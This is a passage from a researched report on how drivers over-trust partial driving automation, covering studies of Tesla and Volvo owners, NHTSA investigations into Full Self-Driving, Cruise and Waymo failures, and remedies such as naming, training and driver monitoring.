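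Fridman and colleagues suggested two reasons for their result: drivers learned Autopilot's limits by using it, and they met tricky situations often enough not to trust it too much. In their data, these situations came up about once every 13 miles on Autopilot. If the second reason is right, drivers may become less vigilant as the software improves, as the rare-failure account also predicts. Most of the miles were driven with older versions of Autopilot, so drivers using a better version might behave quite differently.

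*Visual attention and steering wheel control* recorded 16 Tesla owners and found that they looked down or at the central screen more, and took their hands off the wheel more, immediately after switching Autopilot on. The change was too fast for boredom to explain. The owners may have learned on earlier trips that they could relax, or they may have switched Autopilot on because they wanted to pick up a phone. In the second case, distraction would be partly a cause of Autopilot use as well as a result of it.

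### A month in a Volvo

Researchers often film owners who have already used a system for years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit funded by insurers, has instead worked with MIT to follow people from their first day with driver assistance. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

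Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before both updates, Group B between them and Group C after both. The table shows what share of their time on motorways and similar roads the drivers spent on activities such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
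|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B started out less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second fortnight, they spent more than three times as much of their Pilot Assist time on other activities as in the first. This is weak evidence of growing complacency, because the ten drivers in Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total during those two weeks. They spent about a quarter of that time, or nine minutes, on other activities, nearly all of it on things like eating and grooming, so a single long meal could account for much of the increase.

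IIHS states in its news release on the study, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For Groups A and B, this is true only in the second fortnight. Over the whole month, distraction in both groups averaged about 11 percent with Pilot Assist, weighted by hours driven, compared with 14 percent for Group A and 12 percent for Group B in manual driving.

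Drivers in Group A also took both hands off the wheel more often over time. According to a correction to an earlier analysis, given in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), they were 17 times as likely to do so after a month as at the start. The 2024 paper reports that the odds with Pilot Assist in the later fortnight were 17 times as high as in manual driving during the same fortnight, and about ten times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first. Both hands were off the wheel for 6.2 percent of the time, or around four minutes in total for the whole group. Group B almost never let go of the wheel.

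Group C used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable. These drivers were distracted for about a third of that time from the start, although the second update had made the warnings more urgent. However, the researchers had also chosen people for this group who drove more on motorways, and had stressed the system's benefits when introducing the car, whereas Groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Any of these differences could have affected how distracted the drivers were, and their effects can't be separated in this study.

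Group C also used adaptive cruise control without automated steering for nearly 16 hours. They were distracted for about 18 percent of that time, about the same as when they drove manually. As in the San Antonio crash, automated steering may have removed a cue to look up. But drivers chose when to use each system, and may have used Pilot Assist to steer on easier stretches.

Some of the change over the month may have had nothing to do with automation. AAA Foundation (2023), reporting on a separate study of Level 2 cars, suggested that drivers might have grown more comfortable multitasking in the test cars. Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually, though Group B became less distracted.

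### Learning what the alerts require

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people with no experience of Level 2 systems who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot used only the torque sensor to check on drivers. If the sensor registered nothing for a while, the central screen showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, the car sounded tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

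The drivers received 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. They stopped 98 percent of the alerts at the first, silent stage, usually by nudging the wheel. In 126 cases they used a knee or another part of the body.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
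| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers triggered more alerts than in the first week but let fewer of them escalate. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine percentage points, as did the share they spent looking down or over their shoulder.

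The shorter lapses may be safer than the longer ones they replaced, but if they are frequent enough, drivers still spend little time paying attention. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the ten seconds before and after each alert, so they don't know how attentive the drivers were over whole trips. The cars also ran 12 versions of Tesla's software during the study, and the changes could have altered when alerts appeared.

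IIHS president David Harkey blamed the design for teaching people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". The alert data support his criticism. In about half of the first-stage alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. The message also drew drivers' eyes to the screen, so they looked at the road 56 percent of the time during an alert, down from 77 percent before it.

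These drivers had learned accurately how the alerts worked, which is different from over-trusting the car. A driver could time her nudges perfectly without having a view on whether Autopilot would detect a stopped lorry, but the habit would still leave her unprepared for one.

Drivers also differed widely. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts and tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of them, once within two seconds. Ten of the 14 drivers had no lockouts. An average over so small a group can depend heavily on which drivers are in it.

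### Regular users who think they needn't watch

Cameras show what drivers do but not what they believe. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) examined those beliefs by surveying 604 regular users of three Level 2 systems. IIHS first published the results in 2022.

| System | Users surveyed | Comfortable treating it as self-driving | Hands-free driving allowed |
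|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 200 | 53% | Yes |
| Tesla Autopilot | 202 | 42% | No |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 202 | 12% | No |

The 2022 report by Mueller and colleagues describes these users as comfortable letting the system drive "without having to watch the road". All three systems require the driver to watch the road, so this is direct evidence of over-trust. With about 200 users of each system, the true shares could plausibly differ from these by up to seven percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two.

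IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that design and marketing contributed to the differences in how owners used the three systems. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road, so some may have felt safe looking away because they expected the car to alert them. The differences are hard to explain, though, because the systems also had different kinds of users. Most Super Cruise users were men over 50, Autopilot users tended to be younger and were also mostly men, and ProPILOT Assist users were split about equally between men and women.

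Drivers who are comfortable with not watching the road may still watch it. But users of all three systems said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and many had needed to take over suddenly, sometimes while doing something they shouldn't. People may under-report behaviour they know is forbidden. They may also misremember, and some who reported a lockout had confused it with a temporary pause.

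None of these answers shows whether users think of the car as having a mind. In the Slashdot discussion, one driver described a rental car's cruise control as "getting confused" by slow vehicles in other lanes, and the self-described participant in the MIT study wrote that Autopilot "used to be bad about" following the right paint at exits. Both sound like remarks about a person, but both drivers could name specific situations in which the system failed. Someone can therefore talk about a car as an agent and still know some of its limits, though a few comments from technology enthusiasts can't show how typical this is.

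### Afraid of driverless cars, relaxed in their own

People rely too much on driver assistance even though they say in surveys that they are afraid of self-driving cars. In a late-2010s survey by the American Automobile Association, reported in Scientific American, 73 percent of respondents said they would not want to ride in one. Opinion may have changed since then as driverless taxis have become more familiar.

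One explanation is that the drivers who fear self-driving cars and those who over-trust driver assistance are largely different people. Suppose that 73 out of 100 drivers would refuse to ride in a self-driving car, and that ten of the other 27 regularly use driver assistance. If four of those ten feel comfortable not watching the road, then most drivers are afraid and many users over-trust the system, but nobody does both.

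The same person could also do both, because the survey asked about a different kind of car. Unlike a passenger in a driverless car, the owner of a Level 2 car can take the wheel, and she may feel safe for that reason even while she is reading a message and couldn't take over in time. The UK government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, found that drivers' limited understanding of these systems led to both uncertainty and overestimation.

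Fear may also fade with use, and a buyer who is nervous on the first drive may become less watchful. In the AAA Foundation's survey, drivers said they became more willing to give up control and more comfortable without monitoring the car closely as they gained experience. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. But experienced users also drive more miles with Autopilot, so they would have more of the crashes even if they were as careful as beginners.

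## Regulators' files and the failures of driverless cars

Studies that film car owners driving can cover only small groups. The US regulator, NHTSA, receives complaints and crash reports about millions of cars, and it can make a carmaker hand over internal documents. If the reports suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. It may upgrade this to an engineering analysis, which can end in a recall. Two of its investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that drives on city streets as well as motorways. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times.

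### Impaired cameras and missing warnings

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can impair a camera, so Tesla added software to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis.

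According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in these crashes either did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes like these, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A driver at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the alert has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it. With one second's warning, the car would hit it before the driver began to brake.

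Tesla began work on an improved version of the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it called "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the problem with glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know which cars had the technique.

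The engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million. NHTSA (2026) says it will assess whether the software can detect impaired visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

### What a driver infers from silence

Someone who drives into fog knows that she cannot see far, and she slows down. If a friend were driving, she would expect him to slow down too, or at least to say that he couldn't see, and she could fairly take his silence to mean that he could. A driver who thinks of FSD as she would a friend at the wheel will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the cameras are working.

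But detecting an obstacle and detecting that the cameras are impaired are separate tasks for the software, and it can fail at both together. Suppose it notices 90 percent of impairments and never gives a false alert. If the cameras are impaired for one minute in a thousand, then during a minute without an alert the chance that they are impaired is only about one in 10,000. On a road into low sun, where they might be impaired half the time, the chance is

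(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 percent.

In this example, the car's silence is excellent evidence that all is well on most days, but much weaker evidence in glare. A driver who has learned to trust that silence over a year of clear weather will rely on it most confidently in glare, when it is least reliable.

NHTSA asked Tesla in a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), how many examples of fog, glare and dust it had used to train the warning software. This suggests the warning software is itself a learned model, which could miss conditions that were rare in its training data. Making it more sensitive would catch more impairments but also produce more false alerts, which drivers learn to ignore.

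NHTSA also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at her phone might hear a chime but is unlikely to notice a yellow message on the car's screen.

An attentive driver can often see fog or glare and take it as a warning. However, sunglasses or a visor may let her see well enough when a camera cannot, and she may not realize how much worse the camera's view is. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

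In the letter, regulators ask Tesla whether each of 15 public statements implies that FSD is more capable than it is. In one, Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these statements would see no reason to take over in fog. But the letter doesn't show that any of the nine drivers had read them.

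Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, so the defect is still only alleged.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened the other investigation, which covers about 2.9 million Teslas, in October 2025 after reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. These incidents injured 23 people and killed nobody. The table shows the main types of incident, and some reports describe more than one type.

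| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Carmaker's crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering oncoming lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In some of the red-light cases, the car apparently came to a complete stop and then drove into the junction. This is particularly hard for a supervising driver to handle, because the stop is good evidence that the car detected the light, so she has little reason to keep her foot over the brake. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared moves four metres in two seconds, which may be enough to put it in the path of crossing traffic.

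NHTSA is asking whether some manoeuvres happen so unexpectedly that they "forestall the driver's supervision". Tesla usually answers that the driver must always be ready to intervene, which assumes there is time to do so. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether the driver had that time in each crash.

Only some of these incidents are clearly failures of perception. Some drivers complained that the car's display showed the wrong colour for a traffic light, which suggests the software misread it. A car that enters an oncoming lane may have missed the lane markings, or it may have detected them and planned a bad path.

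Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so something about that junction probably caused the error. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but a fix for one junction would not necessarily help at similar ones.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Complaints had risen from 44. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, describes the 62 complaints as an increase from 58 incidents, but those 58 included crash and media reports. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to reply and does not appear to have published a conclusion in this case either.

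### Why the counts do not measure danger

Neither nine crashes nor 58 incidents shows how dangerous FSD is. The rate that matters is

incidents per mile = reported incidents / (share of incidents reported × miles driven with FSD on).

Suppose people drove a billion miles with FSD on during the period of the 58 reported incidents. That would mean one incident per 17 million miles if they reported every incident, or one per 170,000 miles if they reported one in a hundred. In both investigations, NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD on, but it would still need to estimate the share of incidents reported.

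That share can be low even for crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks some crashes may be missing as a result. The share can also change while the driving stays the same, for example when news of an investigation prompts more owners to complain.

Some reports may also give the wrong cause, as the first reports of the Katy crash apparently did. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends.

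Outsiders often cannot check such accounts. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that federal records listed Autopilot or FSD as on in those crashes, but the records were redacted. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* mentions 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Some drivers probably do this, but the number of videos depends on who happens to be filming, so it is not a reliable measure of how common it is.

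Incident reports are still useful for finding out how a system fails. Nine crashes with no timely alert are enough to show that drivers cannot count on the alert, whatever the rate.

### The Cruise crash

In a driverless car, no driver needs to notice that the software has failed, but other people still rely on it. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It happened in these steps:

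1. A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane.
2. The Cruise car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped.
3. Its software classified the collision as an impact from the side. After a side impact, Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was.
4. The car drove on for about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath.

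The car had very little time to avoid the first collision, and a human driver might have hit her too. The dragging was different because the car had already stopped, and a human driver who had just seen a person disappear under the bonnet would know where she was. An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that a side camera had her legs in view, but the software did not keep track of her as a pedestrian. Uber's test car in Tempe also had a person in its sensor data while its software lost the information it needed about her.

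Pulling over was dangerous here because the software had not established what the car had hit or where the person was. Pulling over is a sensible rule after a minor collision, and it probably works well after most side impacts. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

The car had no passenger, and regulators relied on Cruise to tell them what had happened. The company's first written reports to NHTSA didn't mention that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Regulators can also over-trust a system if the company that runs it is their main source of information about its failures.

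### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the autumn of 2025 its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal when the bus is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October.

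According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars did stop or slow down for the buses. While a car waited, however, the software sometimes wrongly calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on to clear the road. In this account, the fault lay in that calculation rather than in recognising the buses. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct buses, and an update in August had changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do.

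The safety risk is much like the one at the red lights. A child who sees a car stop for the bus has good reason to think it will stay stopped. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions related to this fault. It updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by then and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had stopped or planned to.

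The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says that the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The software had been right to stop, and the mistake was the assistant's. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus.

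In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but the cars may have passed other buses without anyone reporting it.

### Floods and closed roads

Two more recalls followed in 2026. On 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road it could not cross. NHTSA (2026) describes the fault as software that may let a car slow and then drive into standing water. Since the car slowed, the software had apparently detected the water but not treated it as a reason to stop.

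In the same month, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove onto closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that they "did not recognize" the signs closing the ramps. On 18 May another seven drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco. According to the report, as quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Among Waymo's recalls, these failures most resemble the perception failures in attack tests, although nobody had altered the signs to fool the cars.

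One passenger told the newspaper that his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. He was right that something had gone wrong, but he had no practical way to take over.

Waymo owns its cars, so it can narrow the operational design domain of the whole fleet at once. On the day of the flood, it restricted driving in bad weather. It also restricted freeway driving while it worked on the construction-zone fault, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo's engineers are better placed than a Level 2 driver to judge when conditions are too difficult for a car, but they too may learn of a limit only after cars have exceeded it.

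A driverless car can hit someone without its perception having failed. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school. Waymo reported minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026), and NHTSA opened an investigation. The child may have been hidden until it was too late for any driver to stop.

### A taxi without a steering wheel

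On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla's defence of FSD depends on the idea that a human will correct the software's mistakes, but a passenger who sees the Cybercab approach a red light too fast has no brake to press.

Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announces an examination of how it did so, including how far it treated some standards as not applying to the car. The examination covers the certification and related issues, and NHTSA does not allege in it that the car drives badly. Separately, a petitioner sent NHTSA three videos as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) shows that in October the agency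 had not yet decided whether to investigate.

### Waymo's low crash rate

Waymo's crash rate is the strongest evidence against reading too much into these failures. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company says it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues reported a similar figure in a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). They found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

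Unlike the Tesla counts, the study has a denominator. It counted crashes regardless of fault and adjusted the human figures to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo drives. Waymo employees wrote it, but a difference this large is hard to explain by small choices in the method. For a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver in one of those cities, the study is good evidence for the Waymo.

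It doesn't support every claim that people might base on it:

- The comparison covered ordinary streets, so it says little about the freeways where Waymo's cars later entered construction zones.
- American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million. The study could not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.
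- The human average includes drunk and reckless drivers, and a careful driver may do much better than it.
- A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash rate.

The result also applies only to Waymo. The low crash rate was measured in cars with Waymo's sensors and restricted operating area, so it is no reason to trust FSD in fog.

Nor does a low crash rate measure resistance to manipulation. The failures that attacks add to each mile of driving are

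attacks met per mile × share of attacks that succeed.

If Waymo's cars met no altered signs in 56.7 million miles, their crash rate would have been the same whether they could resist every attack or none. The study can show that attacks did not cause many crashes during that time, but not what would happen if attacks became common.

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same errors. Five Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on one day, and seven drove between cones near San Francisco on another. Human drivers differ more from one another, so a confusing sign will usually fool only some of them. An altered sign that fools one Waymo car might fool most of the others that pass it until somebody removes the sign or Waymo intervenes.

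## Names, warnings, driver monitoring and liability as remedies

Engineers can restrict a whole fleet of driverless taxis in a day, but Level 2 cars depend on millions of drivers. Regulators, carmakers and courts have tried to reduce over-trust in these cars through clearer names, training, driver monitoring and damages. Names and training can change people's beliefs about a car, but there is much less evidence that they change how people behave at the wheel.

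### What the name "Autopilot" suggests

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers gave each driver two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random, and asked which activities would be safe with each system on. They did not mention the carmaker or describe the systems.

According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 percent of people asked about the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others. About 800 people judged each name, so chance could easily move the 48 percent by three or four points, which is too little to explain a gap of at least 15 points.

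This is good evidence that a product name can raise people's expectations. Dorsch and Deroy found no increase in perceived competence when they called AI "trustworthy", perhaps because "Autopilot" is a more specific claim. But some respondents must have connected "Autopilot" with Tesla, so part of its effect may come from the company's reputation, which a new name would not change.

The survey also shows that people learn little about a system from its name. At most a third of respondents thought it safe to let go of the wheel with Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that allowed it. Yet in the later IIHS survey of regular users, Super Cruise owners were the most likely to feel comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Owners learn about a system from using the car as well as from its name.

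California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, took action against Tesla for false advertising over the names of its driving systems. Its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says that from May 2021 Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then and still could not in 2025.

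According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, and that the case violated the company's right to free speech. An administrative judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

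Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla also sued that month to overturn the ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* quotes Tesla's complaint that the agency had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser.

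The new name states the driver's duty, which is an improvement and costs almost nothing. However, the DMV only had to decide whether the old names were misleading, and Teoh measured only beliefs, so neither finding shows whether the names made anyone drive worse. A buyer who reads "Supervised" may watch the road more carefully in her first week, but the word is unlikely to have much effect after a year in which the car has needed no help.

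### Teaching drivers the limits

IIHS also tested whether training helps people understand a car's display. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and had to say whether adaptive cruise control and lane centring were active and, if not, why. Half first received a brief introduction to the icons, such as a steering wheel that turned from green to grey when lane centring stopped.

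Most untrained participants struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. Many trained participants could tell, though they often couldn't explain why it had stopped. A more dangerous misunderstanding persisted despite training, as most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. The display showed a grey car icon whenever the system detected nothing ahead, so it showed the same icon for an empty road and for a road with a stopped lorry beyond the sensor's range.

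The volunteers gave these answers in a quiz. They knew they would be asked about the icons, and they had no car to control. A driver has to notice a small grey symbol without being asked, and then act on it.

The evidence on behaviour is less encouraging. More than a quarter of the drivers on the Swedish test track hit the obstacle despite their instructions, although there was no untrained group for comparison, so the instructions may still have prevented some crashes. In the month-long Volvo study, the groups who had heard more about the system's limits were much less distracted at first than the group who had heard more about its benefits, but most of that difference had gone by the second fortnight. This is consistent with experience gradually outweighing the instructions, though the groups also differed in other ways.

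A warning about altered signs would be even harder to use. Suppose a driver at 30 mph sees a stop sign 60 metres ahead. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she needs about 33 metres to stop, which leaves her two seconds to decide whether to act. In that time, as Zhang and colleagues describe the task, she would have to notice the alteration, realise the software might misread the sign, and work out what the car would do next.

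Drivers cannot rely on the car to alert them when they need to take over, because software that misreads a sign with high confidence detects no problem that would trigger an alert.

A simpler rule would be for the driver to brake at any stop sign if the car has not begun to slow where she would have. She could follow it without knowing anything about adversarial examples, and it would also work when the sign was dirty or the car had no stop-sign function. The rule would not help with the dirty-road patch, which takes the car out of its lane faster than most drivers can react. It also requires her to watch the road, a habit that driver assistance tends to weaken.

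### Monitoring the driver

Driver monitoring can work without changing what the driver believes about the car, if it is hard to evade. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla owners shared ways to defeat the steering-wheel sensor, such as wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel.

A piece of fruit wedged in the steering wheel is less likely to fool a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, but Ford's camera failed to detect that the drivers were distracted just before the BlueCruise crashes. After those crashes, the NTSB called for better driver monitoring and stronger federal rules on automation, according to Skores.

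The largest test of stricter monitoring began in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automated steering, and suspended its use for drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

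Some crashes would still happen after a partly effective recall, so crashes after a recall don't show that it had no effect. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, for similar roads and drivers.

In March 2024, IIHS began rating such safeguards, including how a system monitors drivers and how quickly its alerts escalate. Of the first 14 systems, it rated 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The ratings give carmakers a target, but they measure a system's design, not how attentive its users are.

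In Europe, a United Nations regulation that took effect in 2024 requires new Level 2 systems approved under it to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. Euro NCAP, which tests cars for European buyers, grades driver assistance partly on how well it keeps the driver involved. In 2020 it gave a Tesla Model 3 high marks for technical assistance but only a "moderate" grade overall, because the car did too little to engage the driver. Such grading at least discourages carmakers from improving the steering while neglecting driver supervision.

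A common objection to stricter alerts is that annoyed drivers will switch the system off and lose its safety benefit. IIHS itself says that drivers often find audible alerts annoying. Suppose a system prevents *b* crashes per million miles compared with manual driving, and stricter alerts prevent *g* more among the drivers who keep using it. If a share *q* of drivers switch it off, the alerts do more harm than good only when

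*q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *g*.

If the two benefits were equal, more than half of all drivers would have to switch the system off before the alerts did net harm. If automated steering prevented few crashes, losing some users would matter even less. The size of that benefit is uncertain, and IIHS president David Harkey said only that current automation "could potentially improve safety". Drivers who switch off automated steering also normally keep automatic emergency braking.

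Drivers in Mueller and colleagues' month-long Tesla study kept using Autopilot despite its frequent alerts, which is a little evidence against the objection. But they could silence those alerts by nudging the wheel, and they might have been less patient with alerts that required them to put down a phone.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

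The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence as it stood before the trial. Unlike the cars in many of the crashes that the NTSB investigated, the car in this case detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no alert and did not use its emergency brakes, so better perception alone would not have prevented the crash.

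McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but it kept steering while he went faster. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in 11 seconds at 62 mph.

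The driver's testimony shows how specific over-trust can be. He said he had understood that driving safely was his job and that the car would not stop at signs or traffic lights, but had thought that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". A general warning to stay attentive would not have corrected that belief. He testified after the crash, when he had reason to blame the car, and Tesla disputed what he had expected.

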